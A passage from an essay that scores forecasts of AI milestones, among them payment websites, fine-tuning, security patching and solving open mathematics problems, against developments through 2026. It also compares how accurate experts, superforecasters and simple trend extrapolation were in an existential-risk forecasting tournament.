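| Build a payment website | By 2028 | Almost certainly | Yes, if account details come with the specifications |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 | Probably, for many papers | Unclear |
| Wire a house | 2040 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Run a study and write the paper | 2042 | Probably, for some questions | Unclear |
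| Solve an unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Yes | Yes |

**The payment website.** Agents have already written a web browser and a compiler, both of which are harder to build than an ordinary online shop. The survey's phrase "secure payment integration" also suggests connecting the site to an existing payment company, which is much easier than building a system to process cards.

A public test of the whole task would make the verdict more certain. The Remote Labor Index doesn't provide one, because it leaves out back-end development, where most of the security risk lies. In a good test, an outsider would buy something, ask for a refund, submit the same payment twice and try to change the price in the browser before paying.

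A lab could meet the human-input condition mostly by preparing for it, as with the bakery's bank credentials. It could easily open an account with a payment company first and include the login details in the specifications, so the milestone is very likely feasible before its date.

**Fine-tuning** is the easiest of the seven, because the description sets no minimum improvement and the agent can check its own progress by running the benchmark. Some of the RE-Bench problems on which Gemini 3 Pro did well in 2025 are considerably harder.

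The lack of a minimum does make a trivial pass possible. On a 500-question test, a model that answers 60% correctly has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points:

√(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022

A one-point gain could therefore be luck, and an agent that tried ten versions and reported the best would probably find a gain that size without teaching the model anything. Requiring a larger gain on questions the agent had never seen would prevent this. Current agents could almost certainly meet that standard too, at least for a narrow skill the model hadn't already learned. Given computing power and the model files, they need no further human help.

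The survey's milestone for patching a security flaw lets the AI choose both the flaw and the project, which makes the task much easier than defending a particular program. The AI can meet it by patching one minor flaw among millions of lines of code.

AI met the human-input condition early. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, automated systems found and patched real flaws in widely used open-source software without human involvement. Teams had built those systems for the purpose, which the definition of "feasible" allows. The wording does not require the project's maintainers to accept the patch, and an agent that finds flaws faster than volunteers can review the fixes may not make the software safer.

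**Replicating a paper.** The answer depends on the paper. Some machine learning studies publish all their code and need only an afternoon of computing, while others omit settings that affect the results. A person would often email the original researchers to ask for these. For an agent, a reply would arguably count as human input, so a strict reading limits the task to papers that describe their methods fully. Agents can probably replicate many of those, but the survey doesn't specify what share they must replicate.

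**Running a study and writing the paper.** Designing a study is fairly similar to METR's evaluation-design task, and METR's staff considered none of the models' work on that task useful.

The evidence from mathematics is more encouraging. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model, published as papers. But the company also promised to improve the citations, explanations and presentation of future releases, which conference reviewers judge when deciding whether a paper is clear enough to accept.

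An accepted paper would be weaker evidence than it seems. If each AI-written paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a lab that submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^20). If researchers chose the best of the 20 or corrected its references, they would also break the condition about human input. A leading lab could probably get an acceptable paper on some questions without such help, but it is much less certain that an agent could write one on any reasonable question it was given.

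To wire a house, the robot has to pull cable through walls, work in awkward spaces and leave the house safe to live in. It may use drawings of the house, but it would fail if a person had to hand it a tool or free a snagged cable. Robots may be able to do some of these steps separately, but they probably can't yet do the whole job in an unfamiliar building.

AI can therefore already do at least four of the seven. If each forecast followed the curve 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the number of years to its 50% date, the expected number achieved after three years would be about 1.3. The real curves have other shapes, but they would have to differ greatly from this one to make four successes likely.

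### Proofs that came decades early

The biggest miss is in mathematics. In 2023, researchers put the solution of a long-standing unsolved problem 27 years away, which implies about a 7% chance within three years on the same simple curve. By November 2026, AI had played a central part in solving two of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey had used as its example.

OpenAI announced the first in September 2026, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The company also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to the theory blog Computational Complexity (2026). The case is a less clear test of whether AI can work alone, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was pursuing a related approach with Levent Alpöge, had been in contact with OpenAI.

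The second was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes another check, run by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

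The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but the proof doesn't settle the forecast because it doesn't meet the survey's condition about human input. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta report that describes months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relates Alpöge's own account, in which Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

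OpenAI's October results settle the question instead. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from one prompt to a single agent, which is almost exactly what the survey describes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems. About 234 of the results (63%) are full solutions. The results cover 90 problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

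The success rate was 9% (372/4,000), but the survey's milestone requires the AI to solve only one problem from a list. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which still leaves far more than one. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result used roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing.

The evidence on human input is less complete than the evidence on the mathematics. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints. But a hint in the first prompt wouldn't break the survey's rule, which forbids only human input after that prompt.

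The older theorem task is harder to judge because the AI also has to think of the theorems, whereas people supplied the problems in October. A lab could ask a model to propose and prove its own conjectures, and the results suggest that many would be correct, but it is less clear whether they would interest a top journal. The table therefore lists "probably yes" for this task, which the fixed-years respondents of 2016 gave a 5% chance.

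A correct proof is also not the same as a publishable article. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide takes the central inequality from the Lean code without proving it. Explaining the ideas to other mathematicians may take much longer than finding the proof did.

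Forecasters who could update every day also missed the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." If so, they were about nine years too late even after seeing AI's progress since 2023, including OpenAI's October results. The error is partly excusable because outsiders couldn't see the months of private work behind the proof.

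### Robots and the order of the milestones

In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 55% chance that AI would fold laundry within ten years and a 5% chance that it would prove publishable theorems. In 2023, researchers expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a famous mathematics problem. AI has now solved such problems, while the laundry milestone is tentatively scored as unmet and house wiring still looks distant.

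One likely reason is that some attempts are easier to check than others. A computer can check a proof in Lean automatically, so a model can try many approaches and learn which steps work. Benchmark scores and, to a lesser extent, repairs to security flaws can also be checked this way. When a robot wires a wall badly, it has used up cable and time, and someone has to inspect the result. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky makes a related prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof will extend to "anything you can definitely test".

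This explanation fits the seven projects fairly well. A program can at least partly test the ones AI can clearly do, while the research paper depends on reviewers' opinions and the wiring requires physical work. The explanation suggests that forecasters consider how easily an AI can check its own attempts, as well as how hard people find the task. It doesn't explain the games, which also keep score automatically. The practice limits and labs' loss of interest probably matter more there.

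### Experts, superforecasters and simple trends

AI researchers aren't the only group whose forecasts have come due. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

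| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The four questions are not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. If they were independent, an observer who had trusted both groups equally would now favor the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). If the four count as a single surprise, the typical ratio of about 2.8 is a much weaker reason to prefer the experts.

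The climate results make the experts' advantage on AI look less like better judgment. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

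Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these methods because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than assuming no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend.

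These results support combining many people's forecasts of agent milestones and comparing the combined forecast with a plain extrapolation. LEAP's panelists departed from such an extrapolation by expecting growth in METR's time horizon to slow sharply after 2026.

Short-run accuracy in the tournament is a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to believe. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risks were all close to zero. The relative positions of superforecasters and experts can also change. In 2022, superforecasters were more skeptical about AI than experts, but by spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave an earlier date for AGI than experts did.

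Another set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.
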